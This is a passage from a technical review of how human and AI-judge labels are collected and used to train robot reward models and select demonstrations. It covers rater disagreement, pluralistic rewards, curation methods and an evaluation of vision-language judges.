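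Independent mistakes by raters do little damage to a reward model. Suppose everyone prefers execution A to execution B but chooses B by mistake 6.4% of the time. A still wins 93.6% of comparisons, and the fitted scores differ by ln(0.936/0.064), or about 2.7. The mistakes shrink the gap, but A stays ahead as long as raters are right more than half the time.

Slips also make each label less informative. When opinion is nearly balanced, a slip rate of 6.4% shrinks the apparent lead of the preferred execution by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.064, or about 0.87. The number of labels needed to measure that lead grows with the inverse square of this factor, so a team needs about 1/0.87², or 1.3, times as many labels as it would without slips. At that slip rate, a team that can collect 3,000 labels would probably learn more from 3,000 pairs judged once than from 1,000 pairs judged three times. To measure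 disagreement, it would still need several people to judge a sample of the pairs.

### When raters want different things

Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer a fast robot and 40% always prefer a careful one. Two randomly chosen raters agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The fast robot wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the careful robot's.

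A crowd without any division can produce the same numbers, if every rater has only a weak preference for the fast robot and chooses it 60% of the time. To distinguish the two crowds, researchers can show each rater the same pair twice:

| | Divided crowd | Uniform crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons the fast robot wins | 60% | 60% |
| Two raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| Gap in fitted scores | 0.41 | 0.41 |
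| A rater makes the same choice again | 100% | 52% |

Real people who prefer the careful robot will sometimes choose the other one by mistake too. If each rater in the divided crowd chose against their own preference 6.4% of the time, they would repeat their choices 88% of the time but agree with one another only about 52% of the time. The test works best if the repeated pairs are unmarked and well separated, so that people don't just repeat an answer they remember.

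*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) included a test of this kind. Ten people looked at 1,800 images of everyday scenes and selected which of five reasonable actions they would like a robot to take in each. The researchers showed each person 20 of the scenes twice without telling them, and gave more weight to people whose answers changed less. The weight is the share of actions that a person selected both times or neither time. This measure is quite lenient, because people selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, and someone who picked that many at random would still get a weight of about one half.

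Zhang and colleagues also chose the ten participants from twenty volunteers because their answers to a questionnaire about personality and attitudes to robots differed most. This is a good way to study how preferences vary, but it could exaggerate how much ordinary users disagree.

When three people have judged every pair, researchers can get a rough indication of whether disagreements come from independent slips, without having anyone judge a pair again. Wang and colleagues used the majority vote of their three annotators as the reference answer, although the annotators split two to one on 43 of the first 200 pairs. If these splits came from independent slips, each annotator should have dissented about equally often. If one annotator dissented in most of them, that person was probably either less careful or looking for something different.

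Comparing raters in this way requires them to see the same pairs. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) breaks down the preferences of five people who compared movements by robot hands. Most preferences matched the overall result. Some of the differences may have come from the recordings, because each person received a different random selection.

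### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf and colleagues ran the main experiment on how human labels affect training. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run using the choices of 2,033 people in 46 countries. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of recordings for each task. They read a description of the task and chose the first recording, the second, "equally preferred" or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. After discarding the pairs that most people couldn't judge, the researchers trained the reward model on 100 of the rest.

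For comparison, they trained other policies with a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the recording with the higher score on a hand-written reward for the task. Most research on preference learning uses such programs because human labels are expensive.

Across the three tasks, Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The walker's first movements were mostly random, so few pairs had a clear winner. People probably agreed more later because one recording in a pair was more often a better example of the task, as Metcalf and colleagues suggest.

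The table shows how well each policy did on the hand-written reward, relative to a policy trained directly on that reward:

| Stage of training | Who labelled | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
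| Average after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's labels worked better than the program's after the first round, when agreement was lowest. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, since people could rate two random movements as equally good but the program always preferred one. The two kinds of label then gave similar results until the last round, after which the policies trained on human labels did worse.

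Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well once its behaviour is close to the target. The labels for walking support this, since they matched the program's less often in the last two rounds. But for standing, where the final gap was largest, they matched slightly more often towards the end.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured success. They judged every policy by the same hand-written reward that the program used to label recordings, which favours the program. For standing, people agreed strongly with one another on most pairs by the eighth round, but their labels matched the program's less than they did for the other two tasks. They may have shared a mistake, or an idea of good standing that the hand-written reward doesn't capture. People's judgement wasn't perfect either, because the policy they taught to walk sometimes had both feet off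 the ground, which is running.

To find out whether agreement helps to identify good training data, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on different sets of 100 pairs from the first round:

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training only on high-agreement pairs did not meaningfully help, and for walking it was clearly worse than training on randomly selected pairs. This may be because people agree most on obvious cases, which teach the reward model only obvious differences. Some agreement does seem to matter, since the low-agreement pairs gave the worst results on all three tasks. However, the test was limited to the first round, and because only 173 pairs were usable, the high- and low-agreement sets shared 27 pairs.

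The experiment is also weak evidence of how disagreement affects a team with one rater per pair. If kappa is a rough guide to the reliability of a single answer, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 50 answers a reliability of about 0.85 in the first round and 0.98 in the last. Another 50 people would then have produced similar labels, even though any two people agreed little in the first round. A team that asked only one person per pair would have had much noisier labels.

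### Reward models for physical robots

No later study seems to have trained a physical robot on the choices of several people and reported how much they agreed. Chen and colleagues used a physical robot but only one expert. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBOMETER* that preference labels for robot executions are scarce, and they trained a reward model without collecting more. They used over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and generated the comparisons automatically. The preferred recording is the one that shows more progress, matches the instruction, or plays forwards when part of the other plays in reverse.

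These comparisons hardly depend on execution quality, so they avoid most disagreements about it. Two successful demonstrations of the same task both count as full progress, so the model never learns that one was better. It also receives only eight frames of each recording, a limit Liang and colleagues set to keep it from using length as a sign of quality. A fast robot and a slow one that pass through the same positions would therefore look much the same. The approach suits a reward for finishing the task, but it can't determine whether the robot should be quick or careful.

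### Learning more than one reward

If raters do want different things, a model can learn several rewards and estimate how many people hold each. Anonymous choices between two executions may not contain enough information for this. Suppose half of a crowd ranks a fast robot first, a medium one second and a careful one third, and the other half ranks them in the reverse order. Each robot wins half its comparisons with each of the others, as it would if everyone had guessed. But if people rank all three at once, the medium robot always comes second, whereas guessers would put it second a third of the time.

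Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, therefore ask people to rank several executions. Their model assumes that each ranking comes from one of M kinds of rater, each with its own reward. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by having a rater pick a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. With enough rankings of K executions, theory guarantees that the model can separate the kinds of rater if

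M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the half brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six executions per ranking are enough for two kinds of rater, and eight are enough for six.

They tested this with 351 recordings of a physical robot putting a banana on a shelf. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals. The middle shelf was for fruit but was already full, so other fruit might fall. The bottom shelf had plenty of room but held toys. The recordings varied in which shelf the robot used, how fast it moved, where it gripped the banana and where on the shelf it let go.

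Twenty-six people took part online in 13 pairs. The researchers told them there was no correct choice and asked each person which shelves they preferred. Each pair then ranked 40 sets of six recordings. For the first 30 sets, one person had a 60% chance of answering and the other had a 40% chance, and the model wasn't told who had answered. An algorithm picked 15 of these sets to be as informative as possible, and the other 15 were random. The last ten sets tested how well the model could predict the rankings.

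The model learned significantly faster from the selected sets than from the random ones, but both led to similar predictions after 15 rankings. Selecting the sets reduced the data needed by only about 10%. Myers and colleagues suggest that the task was easy to learn because the recordings differed in only a few ways.

This shows that a model of two kinds of rater can learn from real people's rankings of a physical robot. The researchers considered it unsafe to train a policy on the robot, so they didn't show that it would then serve those people better. Their main evidence that one reward isn't enough comes from 100 pairs of simulated raters. As rankings accumulated, the two-reward model's estimates of what the raters wanted became more accurate, while the typical error of a one-reward model stayed about the same. That test favours two rewards, since a single reward can't match two raters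 who want different things, however much data it has. The researchers also had to specify the number of kinds of rater in the model.

Other methods adapt to each user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden description of what a user wants and adjusts both the reward and the policy to it. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues instead look for the main ways preferred executions differ from rejected ones. A new user's answers to a few comparisons then determine how much each difference counts.

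Kalra and colleagues tested their method in a simulated kitchen, where each simulated user wanted the robot to do a different task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle:

| Possible tasks | Result | One reward for all | Personal reward, raters anonymous | Personal reward, raters identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Choices predicted | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| | Tasks completed | 27% | 33% | 83% |
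| 3 | Choices predicted | 53% | 83% | 84% |
| | Tasks completed | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | Choices predicted | 55% | 72% | 78% |
| | Tasks completed | 0% | 5% | 66% |

A single reward predicted users' choices little better than chance. A version trained on anonymous labels predicted them much better, but the robot still rarely did what the user wanted. The robot did far better when the training data recorded which labels came from the same person. A method can therefore predict preferences well and still train a poor policy. Users who want different tasks are an extreme case, and people who disagree only about speed or gentleness would probably lose less from sharing a reward.

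### Whether to average

The best argument for a single average reward is that each person usually supplies few labels. Pooling labels from many people cancels out many mistakes, while a reward trained on one person's labels may learn that person's mistakes. A single policy is also easier to test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, 2026) give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, which in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating this for every user's policy would be a heavy burden. A robot in a shared kitchen may also have to pick one way of moving even if the household disagrees.

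A preference label doesn't record how much the rater cares. A fast robot that frightens two patients in ten can still win 80% of comparisons, the same share it would win if those two only mildly preferred a slower robot.

The average can also depend on which executions happen to be in the dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed group ranks options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, if every pair is equally likely to be compared. Under this rule, the best option is the one that wins the largest share of its comparisons with all the others. Suppose that the raters who split 60–40 between the fast and the careful robot also see a clumsy version of the careful one. Everyone thinks it is worse than the careful robot, but those who dislike speed still prefer it to the fast one:

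| Robot | Wins against fast | Wins against careful | Wins against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The careful robot now has the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer the fast one. Raters could exploit this. If all those who prefer the fast robot falsely claimed to prefer the clumsy robot to the careful one, the careful robot's average would fall to 40% and the fast robot would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people whose feedback trains their own robot might.

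Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the data affected people's choices, and a system can avoid options that might score very badly. In their tests on chatbots, avoiding such options made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to harmful requests. But a wide range could come from differences between raters or from random slips, so it doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

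A compromise is to learn one reward for each group of similar people. Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 simulated users, who each gave 50 or 100 good-or-bad labels to short recordings of simulated walking robots. Their method repeatedly assigns users to groups and updates each group's reward. With accurate labels, average satisfaction was higher with three or five groups than with one reward for everyone or one for each user, and the least satisfied 30% also fared better. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. They haven't yet tried the method with real people or physical robots.

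For now, averaging makes most sense where people share a standard, such as not dropping things, and separate rewards where their preferences are stable and opposed. A team that doesn't know which applies can attach an anonymous code to each rater's labels and repeat a few pairs. It can still average the labels later, but without the codes it may never be able to separate the groups.

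## Labelling and selecting demonstrations

Many robots learn by imitation instead of from a reward. In *behaviour cloning*, a policy learns to reproduce the action recorded for each situation in a set of demonstrations. It copies poor actions along with good ones, so teams often remove poor demonstrations before training. But removing them may not help, even if every rater agrees that they look poor, because a well-executed demonstration isn't always useful for training.

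### Why quality and usefulness differ

A person steering a robot might drop a spoon, pick it up again and put it in a rack. This would score lower under most rubrics. But a policy trained only on flawless demonstrations has no example of what to do after a drop, and its own small errors can lead to situations that no demonstration covers. The clumsy recording provides an example of recovering from a drop, although the policy may also learn to drop the spoon.

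A smooth demonstration may add nothing if the dataset already has many like it. It may also use a method that works for a skilled person but not for the robot. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) give the example of gripping a spoon by the edge of its head, where it can easily slip out when a policy copies the grip.

Both rater disagreement and the gap between quality and usefulness limit what selection can achieve. If a team keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations, and scores follow a bell curve, it gets roughly this share of the improvement it would get by picking the most useful ones:

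share = √r × c

Here r is the reliability of the scores, and c is the correlation between a demonstration's quality, as a very large panel would rate it, and its usefulness to the policy. Among the successes in Genua and colleagues' data, one rater's scores had an r of 0.58. If c were 0.5, one rater's scores would capture 38% of the possible improvement, and the average of three raters' scores would capture 45%. Scores from raters who agreed perfectly would capture only 50%. This is a simplification, because a demonstration's usefulness depends on what else is in the dataset, but extra raters can't make up for a low c.

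### Selecting by human quality labels

The best evidence on human labels comes from RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks whose demonstrations are sorted into tiers from low to high quality. The tiers reflect the skill of the person steering the robot, not a separate rating of each demonstration. According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), RoboMimic showed that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations can significantly improve a policy.

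Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, compared selection by these tiers with selection by each demonstration's estimated effect on the policy. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it, and give each execution +1 for a success or −1 for a failure.
3. For each demonstration, estimate how much more likely the actions in each execution would become if that demonstration counted slightly more in training.
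4. Multiply each estimate by +1 or −1 and take the average.

A demonstration scores well if training on it makes the actions in successful executions more likely, regardless of how it looks. When Agia and colleagues combined this score with a computed measure of quality, policies trained on the selected demonstrations beat those trained on demonstrations selected using the human tiers in three of five comparisons. Another method, which selected only for quality, kept the best demonstrations according to the tiers, but policies trained on them did no better than policies trained on demonstrations chosen for their effect, and sometimes did worse.

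The value of selecting demonstrations also varied by task. For lifting an object, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For a harder task with two arms, the best policy used fewer than a third of them. For fitting a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so even those correctly labelled as low quality were worth keeping.

*Learning to Discern* (2023) used human-style labels on a physical robot. A model learned from demonstrations marked good, okay or bad, then picked out good ones from an unlabelled set. The study reports that policies trained on high-quality demonstrations completed tasks more robustly and efficiently. No study seems to have had several people rate demonstrations, measured their agreement, and then trained a physical robot on the ones they preferred.

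### Problems that a rater can't see

Some demonstrations harm a policy in ways that nobody could spot by watching them. In one of Agia and colleagues' physical tests, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, and sliding stopped working. A policy trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. Two filters based on computed quality didn't solve the problem, because they gave the pick-up demonstrations lower scores for their more varied movements. Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the policy raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

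In another test, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out differently if another book lay on top. Each way of pulling appeared more often with one background colour, so the policy partly learned to choose by colour. It succeeded 44% of the time when trained on all the demonstrations and 84% when trained on a selection of them. Each demonstration was fine on its own, so rating them one at a time wouldn't have revealed the fault in the mixture.

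Chen and colleagues also used the robot's own results to select demonstrations. They ran a policy at several stages of training, labelled each execution as a success or failure, and trained a small classifier to distinguish them. They then discarded the demonstrations that the classifier rated most similar to failures. On four physical tasks, this raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 trials per policy. In the discarded demonstrations, the robot tended to approach a strawberry from above or grasp a marker by the edge of its cap. Chen and colleagues argue that people would find such weaknesses hard to recognise, but they didn't test this claim.

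With this approach, people only have to judge whether the robot completed the task, which is the judgment they agree on most. It also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds and enough robot time to run it. In one simulated task, ten executions at each stage were enough to raise the average success rate from 79.9% to 92.0%.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) finds that scores computed only from the robot's actions miss structural defects that make policies worse. It distinguishes demonstrations that harm a policy from those that only look unusual, and the same distinction applies to human ratings.

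### Selecting by a computed quality score

For *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether their 0-to-5 score picks out good training data. In a simulator, a policy put objects into a basket while the researchers disturbed it, for example by opening the gripper too early. This produced 1,926 executions, of which 79% succeeded. They trained new policies on random executions, on successes chosen without regard to quality, or on the highest-scoring executions. Each set had the same number of video frames. They then ran each policy in 200 new scenes:

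| Training frames | Result | Random | Any successes | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Success | 83.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| | Harm | 47.2% | 40.1% | 31.9% |
| 24,000 | Success | 91.4% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| | Harm | 39.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| 47,000 | Success | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| | Harm | 30.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

Choosing demonstrations by score helped most when data were scarce. With the smallest set, it raised the success rate by 4.5 points and reduced harm by 8.2 points compared with choosing successes regardless of score. With the largest set, these gains fell to 1.0 and 2.1 points. With 47,000 frames, randomly chosen executions, including failures, worked about as well as the highest-scoring ones. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more as data grow.

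The scores came from the simulator's record of forces and positions, not from human raters, who would have missed some brief contacts. If one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.58, selecting by them would improve the quality of the chosen demonstrations about three-quarters as much as selecting by the simulator's scores would (√0.58 = 0.76). The test also used the same definition of harm to choose the training data and to judge the policies, which favours selecting by the score. The researchers apparently didn't disturb the robot in the new scenes, so a policy that had learned to recover from mistakes had less chance to benefit.

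Genua and colleagues used their geometric index of precision to select demonstrations in an exploratory test on a physical robot arm. For each of two tasks, stacking cubes and placing a can, they trained one policy on the 100 highest-scoring of 180 demonstrations and another on 100 random ones. The policies trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts at each task. Those trained on random demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at placing a can.

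People had labelled all 180 demonstrations of each task successful, so their labels gave no basis for this selection. But the evidence is thin, and neither task's gap is statistically clear by itself. With the two tasks combined (18 of 20 against 11 of 20), luck in the trials would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That figure leaves out luck in training, since Genua and colleagues trained each policy only once, and a second run on the same demonstrations could produce a noticeably better or worse policy.

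### AI models as raters

An AI model could replace some human raters. A *vision-language judge* reads the instruction, watches the video and grades the execution. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven of these on *RoboGrade*. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers for each label, so a judge can't do well just by always giving the commonest one. Guessing would score 50% on completion and 33% on harm, which has three levels. These were the three judges with the most exact matches to the reference score:

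| Judge | Completion | Harm severity | Retries | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 52.8% | 51.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right about more than 93% of the clips without harm but only 34.1% of those with severe harm. A team that relied on it to remove dangerous demonstrations could therefore keep many of them.

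The score on harm and retries is low partly because a judge's answer counted as wrong unless it also gave the time of each event, usually to within three seconds. The two people who marked when harm occurred in *HomeSafe-Bench* differed by 1.94 seconds on average, so some human answers would presumably fail this rule too.

Combining judges didn't help much, because they made many of the same mistakes. The five most accurate judges were all wrong about the same 63 of the 132 clips with severe harm. A vote among them did worse than Claude alone on completion, harm and retries.

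Completion is also harder to judge on some tasks than on others. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, a detail that may occupy only a few dozen pixels in a video.

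When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to call an attempt a success. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stayed empty, but a judge reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it. Cropping the videos to the part that decided the outcome raised Gemini's average from 77.3% to 79.7%.

Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they came from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the executions in that test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 executions in *FailBench*, it classified 58 as failures. Raw accuracy, like raw agreement, can be misleading when most of the executions in a test have the same outcome.

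Judging quality among successful executions is harder still. Genua and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge, with the same task description and criteria as their fifteen human raters. The rank correlation between its scores and the raters' average was 0.28 for all executions and 0.05 for successes alone. Newer models may do better.

The reward model in *ROBOMETER* can also select training data without human raters. Liang and colleagues used it to pick the 100 most suitable segments for a task from recordings of a two-armed robot doing many things. Other methods also found mostly relevant segments, but more of theirs showed failed or clumsy attempts. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer, policies trained on the segments selected with *ROBOMETER* succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on segments selected with the best alternative. But the model can't measure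 contact forces and hasn't learned to predict danger.

### How disagreement limits tests of a judge

A test against human labels can't show that a judge is better than the people who supplied them. Suppose that a label is wrong with probability e and the judge is wrong with probability j. If their mistakes are independent, they match with probability

(1 − e)(1 − j) + ej

for a yes/no label or a forced choice. The 88% agreement between *RoboGrade*'s two annotators on pairs of videos would arise if each were wrong 6.4% of the time. A perfect judge would then match one annotator on only 93.6% of pairs, and a judge that matched 88% would be as accurate as the other annotator. A match above 93.6% would suggest that the judge shared some of the annotator's mistakes.

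For graded scores, the highest expected correlation for a perfect judge is √r, where r is the reliability of the human scores. On successes, this limit is 0.76 against one of Genua and colleagues' raters and 0.97 against the average of all fifteen. Disagreement between the raters therefore can't explain Qwen3-VL's correlation of 0.05.

Labelling errors matter most for rare events. If 22 of *RoboGrade*'s 132 severe-harm labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score only 83% on that group. Wrongly labelling 1% of the other clips as severe harm would produce that many errors. Nobody has published how often two people agree on harm severity when they label these clips from scratch, so it isn't clear how far 57.1% is below human agreement.

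The choice of test cases also affects the result. *FailBench* leaves out intermediate labels from several sources, such as "suboptimal" and partial progress. Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected about a quarter of the videos and replaced any with wrong or ambiguous labels. That makes the test fairer, but a judge would see more doubtful cases in ordinary use.

### A labelling procedure

The evidence supports six steps for labelling demonstrations, although nobody seems to have tested them together:

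1. **Write the success rule before labelling.** It should specify how exact the result must be, whether it has to last and when an attempt ends. Two experts with a shared rubric agreed on success in 97% of executions in *RoboLineage*. The benefit of the rule itself is untested with people, because no study seems to have compared raters with and without one on the same robot videos.

2. **Record each drop, collision and retry, with its time, before giving an overall score.** *RoboGrade*'s annotators sometimes missed these events when they compared whole videos, and surgical raters agreed more often on a checklist than on a general scale. Separate records also let a team change how much each event counts. With the times, it could cut out a drop and keep the recovery. Chen and colleagues filtered short segments automatically and got nearly the same success rate as with whole demonstrations (93.4%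 against 94.4%), but doing this with events that people have marked is untested.

3. **Have at least three people label the same random subset without seeing each other's answers.** One person can label the rest. The subset should be random because doubtful cases, such as the flagged executions in *RoboGrade*, need more corrections than ordinary ones. The gain in reliability from averaging raters follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, but its effect on a trained policy is untested.

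4. **Show each person some of the same videos twice, unmarked and well apart.** In the study of robot navigation, raters agreed with themselves more than with one another, so some of their differences were stable. Repeats seem to be untested for demonstrations of handling objects.

5. **Keep every individual label, with an anonymous code for the rater.** In Kalra and colleagues' simulated kitchen, robots completed far more of the users' tasks when the training data recorded which labels came from the same person. This is untested with real people who differ over speed or gentleness.

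6. **Allow "cannot tell", and keep it separate from a tie.** Without this option, raters have to guess what the camera missed, as Chang and colleagues' raters did when the robot's arm hid a tissue box. Metcalf and colleagues offered it, but whether it leads to better labels or policies is untested.

A team with 1,000 demonstrations could have two extra people label 150 of them and repeat 50 labels, for a total of 1,350 labels. If any two people disagreed about completion 3% of the time, about seven of the 150 would be in dispute, few enough to discuss one by one. Disputes about quality would be much more common.

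An AI judge could first label whether the robot completed the task. AI judges tend to label unclear attempts as successes, so people should concentrate on checking the attempts labelled successes, especially in tasks that depend on contact. This division of work is also untested.

None of these labels shows whether a demonstration helps the robot. A team can test this by training policies on the selected demonstrations and on an equal number of random ones, several times each, and comparing their success rates. Each policy needs about 100 attempts for a good chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 75% one.
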